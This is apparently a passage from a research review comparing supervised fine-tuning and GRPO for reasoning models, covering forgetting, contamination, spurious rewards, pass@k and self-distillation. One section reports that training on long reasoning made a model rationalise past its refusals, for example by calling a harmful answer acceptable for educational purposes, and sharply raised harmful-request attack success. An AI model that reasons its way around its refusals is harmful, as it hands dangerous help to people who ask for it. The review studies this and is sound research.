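|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.7 / 5.0 | 11.0 / 30.7 | 12.0 / 47.7 | 14.7 / 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.1 / 7.0 | 20.6 / 24.4 | 29.1 / 31.0 | 37.5 / 55.1 |
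| MMLU-Pro | 22.0 / 33.7 | 35.5 / 64.8 | 55.2 / 69.5 | 61.8 / 74.4 |
| IFEval | 35.0 / 33.7 | 49.2 / 47.7 | 54.8 / 56.6 | 64.2 / 68.9 |
| Tokens per LiveCodeBench answer, after training | 28,900 | 22,200 | 17,200 | 12,500 |

The 14-billion-parameter model gained on every test shown, while the smallest gained only on MMLU-Pro. Only the largest model improved substantially at programming, so an experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and schedule would have shown little transfer to code.

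The smallest model's answers stayed close to the token limit. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early and then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times without checking them. Ren and colleagues also measured how well the largest and smallest models predicted each word of the training answers. The smallest model had learned to write at length, but it trailed the largest by the most on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning.

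### A similar fall in instruction-tuned models

The fall also occurs in instruction-tuned models. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine such models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They varied the number of examples from 8,000 to 220,000 and tested the models only on mathematics.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 50% to 45% after training on 8,000 examples. It was well above its starting level with 16,000 examples and reached 66% with 32,000. Smaller models lost more accuracy and recovered less. Gemma-3-1B lost about three quarters of its accuracy with 8,000 examples and still scored 15% after 220,000, down from 24% before this training.

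Long reasoning was again part of the problem. After 8,000 examples, the share of answers in which the Qwen models reconsidered their work rose from under 5% to about 75%. Luo, Li and colleagues argue that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make mistakes. If each step were right 99% of the time and the model never corrected an error, it would complete ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but sixty steps only 55%.

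They tested this on long sums, which require no choice of strategy. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 30% and its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. A smaller Qwen model solved one sum correctly before training, but afterwards it wrote thousands of tokens, repeated the same additions many times and gave a wrong total.

These results resemble the ones from base models, but the cause may be different. Luo, Li and colleagues increased the batch size along with the amount of data, so every model received between 3,000 and 4,000 updates. A shortage of updates therefore can't explain why the runs with 8,000 examples did worst. Their examples may not have been varied enough, or the small batches of eight may have made training unstable.

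The fall also affected later RL. In three small Qwen models, GRPO gave worse results after SFT on 8,000 examples than with no SFT. After SFT on 128,000 examples, it gave better results than with no SFT, even for the smallest model, which scored lower after SFT than before it. A checkpoint's accuracy before RL was therefore a poor predictor of how much RL could improve it.

### The loss of safety

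Long reasoning also made Ren and colleagues' models less safe. They gave each model 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and had GPT-4.1 grade how harmful the replies were. A request counted as a successful attack if the reply got the worst grade.

| Qwen3-14B-Base | Successful attacks | Replies that argued for complying |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| After SFT on solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
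| After SFT with long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The base model often gave a short refusal to harmful requests. After SFT with long reasoning, it tended to give a warning, reason that an answer would be acceptable, for example for educational purposes, and then provide one. Both training sets had the same problems and solutions, which were unrelated to harmful requests, so the long reasoning accounts for most of the damage to safety.

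Greater capability is unlikely to be the main explanation for the more harmful replies, although it might contribute by letting a model answer more fully. The model trained on solutions alone scored higher for the quality of its ordinary replies and was almost as safe as the base model.

Ren and colleagues suggest that long reasoning strengthens a habit of searching for ways around obstacles, and that this habit carries over to refusals. Across checkpoints, the share of replies that argued for complying correlated with the attack success rate at 0.98. But both could have risen for some other reason as training went on, and the researchers counted these arguments by matching set phrases. They don't claim to have found the internal cause.

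Ren and colleagues present the loss of safety as a side effect of generalization, but it is also a failure of retention, because the base checkpoint already refused some harmful requests and training weakened that behavior. Starting from a base checkpoint reduced the influence of earlier safety training on the results but didn't eliminate refusals. The comparison also doesn't show whether RL would have preserved those refusals better, because the GRPO results don't include a safety test.

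### SFT and GRPO on the same problems

Ren and colleagues did compare SFT and GRPO on their other tests. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems, with the same batch size, answer limit and number of updates as SFT. They ran two versions of GRPO, one that rewarded correct formatting only when the answer was also correct and one that rewarded it even when the answer was wrong.

SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning tests. On AIME 2024, the SFT model scored 66.0%, while the GRPO models scored 19.7% and 17.0%. Results on the other tests were mixed. On IFEval, the SFT model scored 68.9%, while the GRPO models scored 65.9% and 69.7%.

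Ren and colleagues warn against concluding from this that SFT is generally better. They matched the number of updates but not the total computation or the number of tokens generated. GRPO is also sensitive to the design of the reward and to entropy collapse, in which a model's sampled answers become so alike that comparing them provides little training signal. SFT also had the advantage of training on a larger model's worked answers, while the model trained with GRPO had to find its own.

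Huan and colleagues' GRPO run did far better from the same checkpoint, which is another reason for caution. The table shows each run's change from its own starting score, in percentage points. The 2026 GRPO run is the version that rewarded format only when the answer was correct.

| Test | SFT, 2025 (1.5 epochs) | GRPO, 2025 | SFT, 2026 (8 epochs) | GRPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +39.0 | +42.7 | +51.3 | +5.0 |
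| LiveCodeBench | −7.8 | +10.9 | +17.6 | +6.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +13.3 | +15.1 | +19.2 | +7.1 |
| IFEval | −26.9 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +1.7 |

The two SFT runs differ by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and by more than 31 on IFEval. The two GRPO runs differ by nearly 38 points on AIME 2024. These differences within each method are large enough to change which method comes out ahead. The best SFT run gained more than the best GRPO run on all four tests, but the research groups used different problems and test settings, and their starting scores on LiveCodeBench were eight points apart. GRPO's more consistent advantage is that neither of its runs lowered any of these scores, while the 2025 SFT run lowered two.

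## Whether base models are neutral starting points and whether gains are new

Starting from a base checkpoint, as Ren and colleagues did, is a clean test only if the checkpoint has had no instruction tuning and its score before fine-tuning reflects what it can do. Neither is safe to assume, because some base models have memorized test questions, some already follow instructions well, and some score badly mainly because they answer in the wrong format.

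### What base models have already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test question and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of questions they completed exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
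| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are base models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only part of each one. It could complete none of the questions in the two tests from 2025, which appeared after its release. The most likely reason for the drop is contamination, meaning that the older test questions were in its training data.

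Wu and colleagues found similar memorization in Qwen3 models. Both sets of experiments on Qwen3-14B-Base used AIME 2024 as the main mathematics test, so some of the gains on that test may come from memorized questions.

Instruction data is harder to detect. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that often uses text written as instructions and answers. A model released as a base checkpoint may already have gone through this stage, and few developers publish their training data. Qwen3-14B-Base's high starting score on IFEval is consistent with this kind of training.

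Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, lowered the base models' scores on MATH-500. They take this as a sign that pretraining had not included the template. The pretraining data could still have included many questions with answers in other formats.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems but varied what earned a reward. One version assigned rewards by coin toss. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its gains in percentage points. The last row comes from the same group's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*.

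| Change | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| RL, rewarding correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| RL, rewarding a plausible wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| RL, rewarding at random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| RL, rewarding any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| No training, reply begins "Let's solve this using Python" | 15.0 | – |
| No training, irrelevant text in the prompt | 19.4 | – |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. On AIME 2025, which has newer questions, correct rewards clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

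The effect depends heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when the reward was unrelated to correctness. Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains when they repeated the training from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which suggests that instruction tuning had already brought out much of what RL brings out in the base version.

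Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each round of updates can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average, but the limits don't always restrict both directions equally. In Wu and colleagues' example, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely become even more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped consistently.

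Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code and then make up the output, since it had no way to run the code. It did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. The opening sentence about Python encouraged the same behavior without any training. In models that lacked this behavior or didn't benefit from it, the sentence lowered scores, from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 41.6% to 22.2% even for Qwen2.5-7B.

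Researchers disagree about whether random rewards bring out a useful habit or memorized answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still did well when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it wasn't only reciting answers. But it stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes the effect as activating memorization shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination by noting that its training datasets are not in Qwen2.5-Math's published list of sources. That is weaker evidence than a completion test, because web pages can contain copies of unlisted datasets.

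Wu and colleagues tested the memorization account with randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when they rewarded accurate answers, and its average score passed the best of 16 answers from the starting checkpoint. Random rewards gave unstable training and little or no gain. This fits memorization, but it doesn't rule out the habit as an explanation. On the ten-step problems, the model's token probabilities were typically much lower, around 0.5, so clipping would have helped little under either explanation.

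The experiment is also some evidence of acquisition, because correct rewards took the model beyond what it could do in 16 tries. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never did this. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a control, which would show how much of a gain doesn't depend on the reward being correct.

### Low scores that hide an ability

Badly presented answers can hide knowledge a base model already has, so training it on almost any set of well-presented answers can appear to add new knowledge.

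Training on Ren and colleagues' mathematics solutions without long reasoning raised all three base models' scores for open-ended replies on AlpacaEval, as graded by a reward model. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 0.53 to 2.11, Qwen3-8B-Base from −0.13 to 1.85, and InternLM2.5-20B-Base from −0.84 to 1.23. The training data contained only mathematics, so it can't have taught the models much about the subjects of these conversations. More likely, they learned to give a clear, complete reply and stop. Training on the short human-written solutions lowered the score in all three models, so the form of the answers mattered.

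Versions with long reasoning gained less than those with solutions only, and Qwen3-14B-Base reached 1.42. This difference makes it much more likely that the tidy final answers caused the gain in conversation, although the 1.42 figure alone would look like transfer from mathematical reasoning.

RL can also make existing abilities look new. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on mathematics and tested them on general questions. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA after RL, and stayed at 19.6% after SFT. Guessing would score about 20%, since each question has five options. The older Qwen2.5-7B started at 77.6% and fell slightly to 76.1% after RL. Qwen3-4B-Base probably had some common-sense knowledge before the mathematics training, even though it initially scored no better than guessing.

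Shi and colleagues also looked for features, or patterns of internal activity, that RL had made stronger on questions only the RL model got right. Amplifying these features in the base model improved its answers without further training, even on tasks that hadn't been used to find the features. One would expect this if RL had mostly strengthened something the base model already had.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for this problem and found that most reported much lower starting scores than the model's developers or standardized evaluations had. In quite a few cases the model scored worse after RL than the starting model did under a proper test. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more careful reading of the answers could have produced the same gains without training.

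### Pass@k

Sampling many answers to each question can reveal an ability that a single answer hides. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. To estimate it for a question, researchers sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model writes ten answers and one is correct. Then pass@1 is $1-9/10$, or 0.1. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 126 of them leave out the correct one, so pass@5 is 0.5. The model's score on a test is its average pass@$k$ over the questions.

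If a starting checkpoint solved a problem once in 100 tries and the trained model usually solves it, training has elicited a rare success more often, which is very useful. Acquisition is more plausible if the checkpoint never solved the problem in thousands of tries.

No value of $k$ marks a clean boundary between the two, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Lucky guesses also raise pass@k when $k$ is large. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Contamination can raise pass@k too, since a memorized answer counts as a solved problem.

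### Does RL go beyond the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare RL models with the checkpoints they started from. These were base models in the mathematics experiments, but already fine-tuned models in the programming experiments, because RL directly from a base model tends to be unstable for programming. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores over the course of GRPO training on competition mathematics, in per cent on 821 held-out problems.

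| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL nearly tripled the model's accuracy when it gave one answer per problem, but with 256 answers per problem, the model solved about 43 fewer problems than it had before RL. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in several model families and in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. They concluded that RL makes a model find correct answers more reliably but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning.

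On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on a filtered set of AIME problems. They found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

These losses are a kind of forgetting that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. Most of the studies that credit RL with good retention score one answer per question, so they could overlook abilities that the model now shows only rarely. The loss isn't inevitable. Most of it came after step 150, and three of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%.

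Yue and colleagues also tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained with SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model, however many tries each was given. By this test, SFT added ability and RL did not, contrary to the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". But as in Ren and colleagues' comparison, only the SFT model learned from a stronger model's answers.

### The replies

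One reply is that the RL runs were too short. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL, a project that continued RL for much longer. ProRL's models kept extending the range of problems they could solve on some hard programming and out-of-distribution tasks, but plateaued on others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, make almost the opposite complaint, that standard RL trains for too long on problems the model can already solve. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.) RL runs often sample eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is $1/8$, and pass@256 is already

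$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4\times10^{-15}$$

More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model to fewer ways of answering, making it worse at other problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

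A model can solve new problems even as its average score falls. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although more went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all its sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. This setup gives wrong answers a negative reward, so training can at least make them less likely, whereas GRPO would get no learning signal from such problems.

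This is good evidence that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves in practice, but weaker evidence that it adds abilities the base model completely lacked. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 tries about 77% of the time, so the base model can probably solve some of the "unsolvable" problems, but only rarely. Sampling it another 256 times would help estimate how many.

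By late 2026, researchers disagree mostly about when RL adds ability, rather than whether it ever can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training problems to get past the base model's limits. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RL is good at making reliable correct answers more frequent, which it distinguishes from preserving rare correct answers and discovering new ones. It recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves, much as Harmon and colleagues did for single answers.

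Evidence from models' internals is also mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed the model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features linked to reasoning whose scores were indistinguishable from zero early in RL and clearly positive by the end. The second result suggests that RL created these features, but a score near zero could also mean that a feature already existed and the model rarely used it for reasoning.

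### "Scalpel vs. Hammer"

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, a workshop paper from July 2025, Rajani, Gema and colleagues claim in the subtitle that GRPO amplifies existing capabilities and SFT replaces them. They trained OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct with both methods on the same school-level mathematics problems, using answers from DeepSeek-R1 for SFT and the model's own answers for GRPO.

GRPO brought a modest gain on MATH-500 and small losses on knowledge tests such as MMLU, while SFT brought a larger gain and larger losses. The KL divergence from the starting checkpoint rose early and steeply under SFT, but slowly and to a much lower level under GRPO.

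The result is hard to interpret because the starting checkpoint, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, had already been through instruction tuning and RL with verifiable rewards. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge this confound and say they chose the checkpoint because it earned rewards better than earlier ones. A second round of RL on such a model may have little left to add, so a small gain isn't evidence that RL only amplifies existing abilities. Rajani and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, which would have tested whether the model already had the abilities. The learning rates for supervised fine-tuning and RL also differed by a factor of about 50.

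Both methods lowered OLMo's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, even though they trained the model on mathematics. OLMo's published training data, which included GSM8K's training questions, helps explain this. The model did well on the test only when the prompt included five worked examples, and Rajani and colleagues suggest that SFT on long reasoning damaged this well-practiced way of using examples. If so, the drop is weak evidence that the model got worse at mathematics.

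SFT had changed the middle layers more than GRPO had, and earlier research had linked parts of these layers to factual knowledge. Rajani and colleagues therefore repeated SFT with those parts frozen. The score on GPQA-Diamond rose above the starting checkpoint's, but most other scores were disappointing, so the experiment didn't establish where the forgetting happens.

### Models with a known training history

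Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by pretraining their own models from scratch. Each model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers knew exactly how many operations each problem required and its subject, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses rarely counted. The pretraining problems already had the same form as the test problems, so little of any gain from RL could come from learning the format.

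In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. GRPO then trained the model on problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems with two to ten operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems it used for training. This matches Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, the difficulty of the training problems mattered. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest improvement was 42%. Training on problems that were much too easy or too hard didn't reliably help.

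The gain on the longest problems is among the clearest evidence that a model can acquire new abilities through RL. The model had not seen problems of that length in pretraining or RL, and before RL it rarely solved one even in 128 tries. It had already learned the operations in pretraining, so the new ability was combining them in longer chains.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the model saw a second kind of story during pretraining. The pretraining problems with this story had only two operations, while the later RL problems had up to 20. When the two-operation problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to the new story. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on 20-operation problems. Such a small amount of exposure would be almost impossible to find in an ordinary base model's training data, but it could determine whether RL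 appears to generalize.

These experiments didn't compare RL with SFT as alternatives. The closest test split a fixed computing budget between RL and mid-training, which here meant ordinary next-token training on problems near the limit of the model's ability. The combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

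## Learning rates, selection rules and software errors

SFT's results in a comparison depend heavily on the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per update) and the training software, and a poor choice of any of these can make SFT look worse than it is. Joshi and colleagues tested how much of SFT's reputation for forgetting comes from such choices. They tuned SFT for retention as well as for learning the new task, and compared it with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains on the model's own answers to avoid forgetting. On two of three new tasks, well-tuned SFT forgot little and did about as well as SDFT.

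### How self-distillation fine-tuning works

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed SDFT for developers who have example answers but no reward. The teacher is a copy of the student with an example answer in its prompt, as in the self-distillation that Zuin and colleagues studied. The prompt also includes an instruction for the teacher to write its own response.

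The student writes an answer, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$L_{\mathrm{SDFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the example and $\hat y$ the student's answer. The teacher's parameters $\bar\theta$ are a slow-moving average of the student's parameters $\theta$. After each update, $\bar\theta$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\bar\theta+\alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05. The student generates the training text, so it is on-policy, as in RL, but the KL divergence is forward, as in SFT.

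The method relies on the teacher being better than the student. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled 42% of requests correctly on its own and 100% with the matching example in its prompt. The teacher also stayed closer to the starting checkpoint than an SFT-trained model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

In the original comparison, SFT raised tool-use accuracy from 42.9% to 63.2% and lowered the average on six older abilities from 65.5% to 56.0%. SDFT raised accuracy to 70.6% and kept the average at 65.4%. But for each method, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reported the setting with the best validation score on the new task, a rule that does not account for forgetting.

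They also tested acquisition directly, with facts about natural disasters in 2025 that the model couldn't have seen in pretraining. It answered none of the questions before training. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 80% after SFT and 98% after SDFT. But SFT trained only on questions and answers, while SDFT's teacher also had the source article in its prompt. Without the article, SDFT scored below 75% on the direct questions, compared with 80% for SFT. The extra information may account for much of SDFT's lead.

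SDFT can't easily teach a model behavior that the model doesn't show when given an example in the prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SDFT did worse than SFT. It also had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, and it took about four times as long to train as SFT.

### Three ways to choose a setting

Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry and tool-use tasks from the SDFT study, plus multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. They measured retention on nine abilities: code, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmful requests. The tests combine those from the SDFT study and from Chen and colleagues' work.

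They call their starting checkpoints base models, but their settings list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Ren and colleagues' objection therefore applies too, and several of the nine tests measure behavior that instruction tuning had strengthened.

For the 7B model, they tried SFT with seven learning rates and three batch sizes, 21 settings in all. SDFT had 42, because they also varied $\alpha$. Then they compared three rules for choosing a setting $\lambda$:

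$$\max_\lambda\ \text{gain}(\lambda), \qquad \max_\lambda\ \big[\text{gain}(\lambda)-\text{drop}(\lambda)\big], \qquad \max_\lambda\ \text{gain}(\lambda)\ \text{ with }\ \text{drop}(\lambda)\le\epsilon$$

The table shows the results for the 7B model in percentage points. Cells with two numbers give the gain and then the drop. The last two columns give only the gain.

| Task and method | Highest gain | Highest gain minus drop | Drop of at most 2 | Drop of at most 3 |
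|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 36.8 / 8.5 | 34.6 / 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 38.3 / 6.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use, SFT | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 28.5 / 2.1 | 28.5 / 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 26.8 / 8.5 | 26.7 / 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

In chemistry, choosing SFT's setting by gain alone adds 2.2 points on the new task but lowers performance on older abilities by 7.1 points. SDFT also needs a rule that considers retention, because on the bar exam, choosing its setting by gain alone adds 0.1 points on the new task and lowers performance on older abilities by 3.1 points.

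Subtracting the drop from the gain on the new task is only one way to weigh the two. Because the drop is averaged over nine abilities, a setting that gained three points on the new task and lost 18 on refusals, with no change in the other eight, would have an average drop of only two points and still score above zero. A developer who cares about one ability in particular would need to limit how far that ability can fall.

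Testing all nine abilities for every setting takes many evaluations, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a smaller set. Scores on most abilities rose and fell together across settings. They used the chemistry results to pick three abilities: general knowledge, mathematics and refusals. On the other two tasks, testing only these three led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine.

### One tool-use question

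The clearest example comes from a separate comparison that used the SDFT study's six retention tests. Its aggressive SFT run used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, and its gentler run used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16.

| Test | Start | Aggressive SFT | Gentler SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (new task) | 41.2 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 67.4 |
| IFEval | 73.3 | 40.1 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
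| HumanEval | 64.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 36.1 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| HellaSwag | 62.0 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| WinoGrande | 71.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Average of the six older abilities | 65.0 | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.4 |

The gentler run gained 1.03 points less on the tool-use test but kept 9.27 more points of earlier ability. The test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A selection rule based only on the new-task score would choose the aggressive run, although the difference in that score is well within the variation between repeated runs.

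In the wider sweep, SFT with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ reached 69.8% on tool use and lost only 2.8 points across the nine abilities, so even under the highest-gain rule the selected setting caused little forgetting. The SDFT study had tried only $5\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$. Its large SFT loss may therefore be due as much to the gap between $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$ as to the selection rule. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the full published loss, for reasons they couldn't identify.

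Joshi and colleagues had only 97 test questions, too few to split, so they used the same questions to choose settings and to report results. This probably makes the reported gains slightly too high for both methods.

Changing the training settings also reduced forgetting when the model learned two tasks in a row. After SFT on chemistry and then tool use at $5\times10^{-5}$, the model reached 64.3% on tool use but lost most of its chemistry skill. With the rate lowered to $10^{-5}$ and a smaller batch for the second task, it learned both tasks and kept its general abilities about as well as with SDFT.

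### The Llama runs again

Joshi and colleagues also re-ran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons between SFT and GRPO, using the released training data and test code. Each cell shows the gain, then the drop, and a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
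| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The first row shows the worst case of forgetting in the original study. With a fifth of the learning rate and an eighth of the batch size, SFT matched GRPO's gain with no forgetting on average. It made about eight times as many updates, each smaller, so it could learn the task without changing the weights much at once.

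GRPO still does better than SFT in the other rows. It gained three points more on IFEval with the larger model, with about the same drop, and did better on both measures when the smaller model was trained on MMLU. Joshi and colleagues report only one GRPO setting per row, so tuning might improve GRPO too. Even so, most of the original gap in forgetting came from SFT's settings.

In Chen and colleagues' own sweep, a lower learning rate failed to reach the target accuracy, but the sweep covered only Self-SFT, at rates of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. It did not include the gentler settings that later worked for Llama 1B, which combined a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ with smaller batches and answers from a larger model.

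The records of the learning rate for the original 8B runs are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues' appendix gives $5\times10^{-6}$ for models of that size, while Joshi and colleagues found $5\times10^{-5}$ in the released training script. The script is more likely to be right, because its rate reproduced most of the published drop on MMLU (33.0 points, compared with 38.5), whereas SFT on IFEval at $5\times10^{-6}$ lost only 1.6 points.

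### The bar exam

The bar exam is the only task where tuning SFT's settings didn't bring it level with SDFT. With forgetting limited to three points, SFT gained at most 7.3 points, while SDFT gained 18.5. When each method used the setting that maximized its gain minus its forgetting, SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot about half as much.

Two thirds of SDFT's advantage in retention came from mathematics and code. SFT lowered the MATH score from 72.3% to 52.9%, while SDFT lowered it only to 70.0%. Training on the model's own text didn't protect instruction following, which fell by about 23 points with either method.

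The 14B model showed the same pattern. On the bar exam, SFT gained 19.9 points and lost 5.3 to forgetting, while SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0. The two methods were again close on chemistry and tool use. The larger model forgot less on the bar exam than the smaller one but still benefited from SDFT.

Many of the bar-exam test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the gains reflect both recall and an ability to handle new cases. These gains are good evidence that SDFT can teach a model this material with less loss of older abilities, but weak evidence that it teaches legal reasoning.

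SDFT also worked over a wider range of learning rates, which helps developers who can't test many. But models trained with it also forgot severely when the rate was high enough. In these experiments, on-policy text made forgetting less likely, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent it.

### Written answers and multiple-choice answers

At the highest learning rate, the average score on tests that need a written response (instruction following, code, mathematics and the two safety tests) fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and method. On multiple-choice tests, the average fell by 3 to 8 points.

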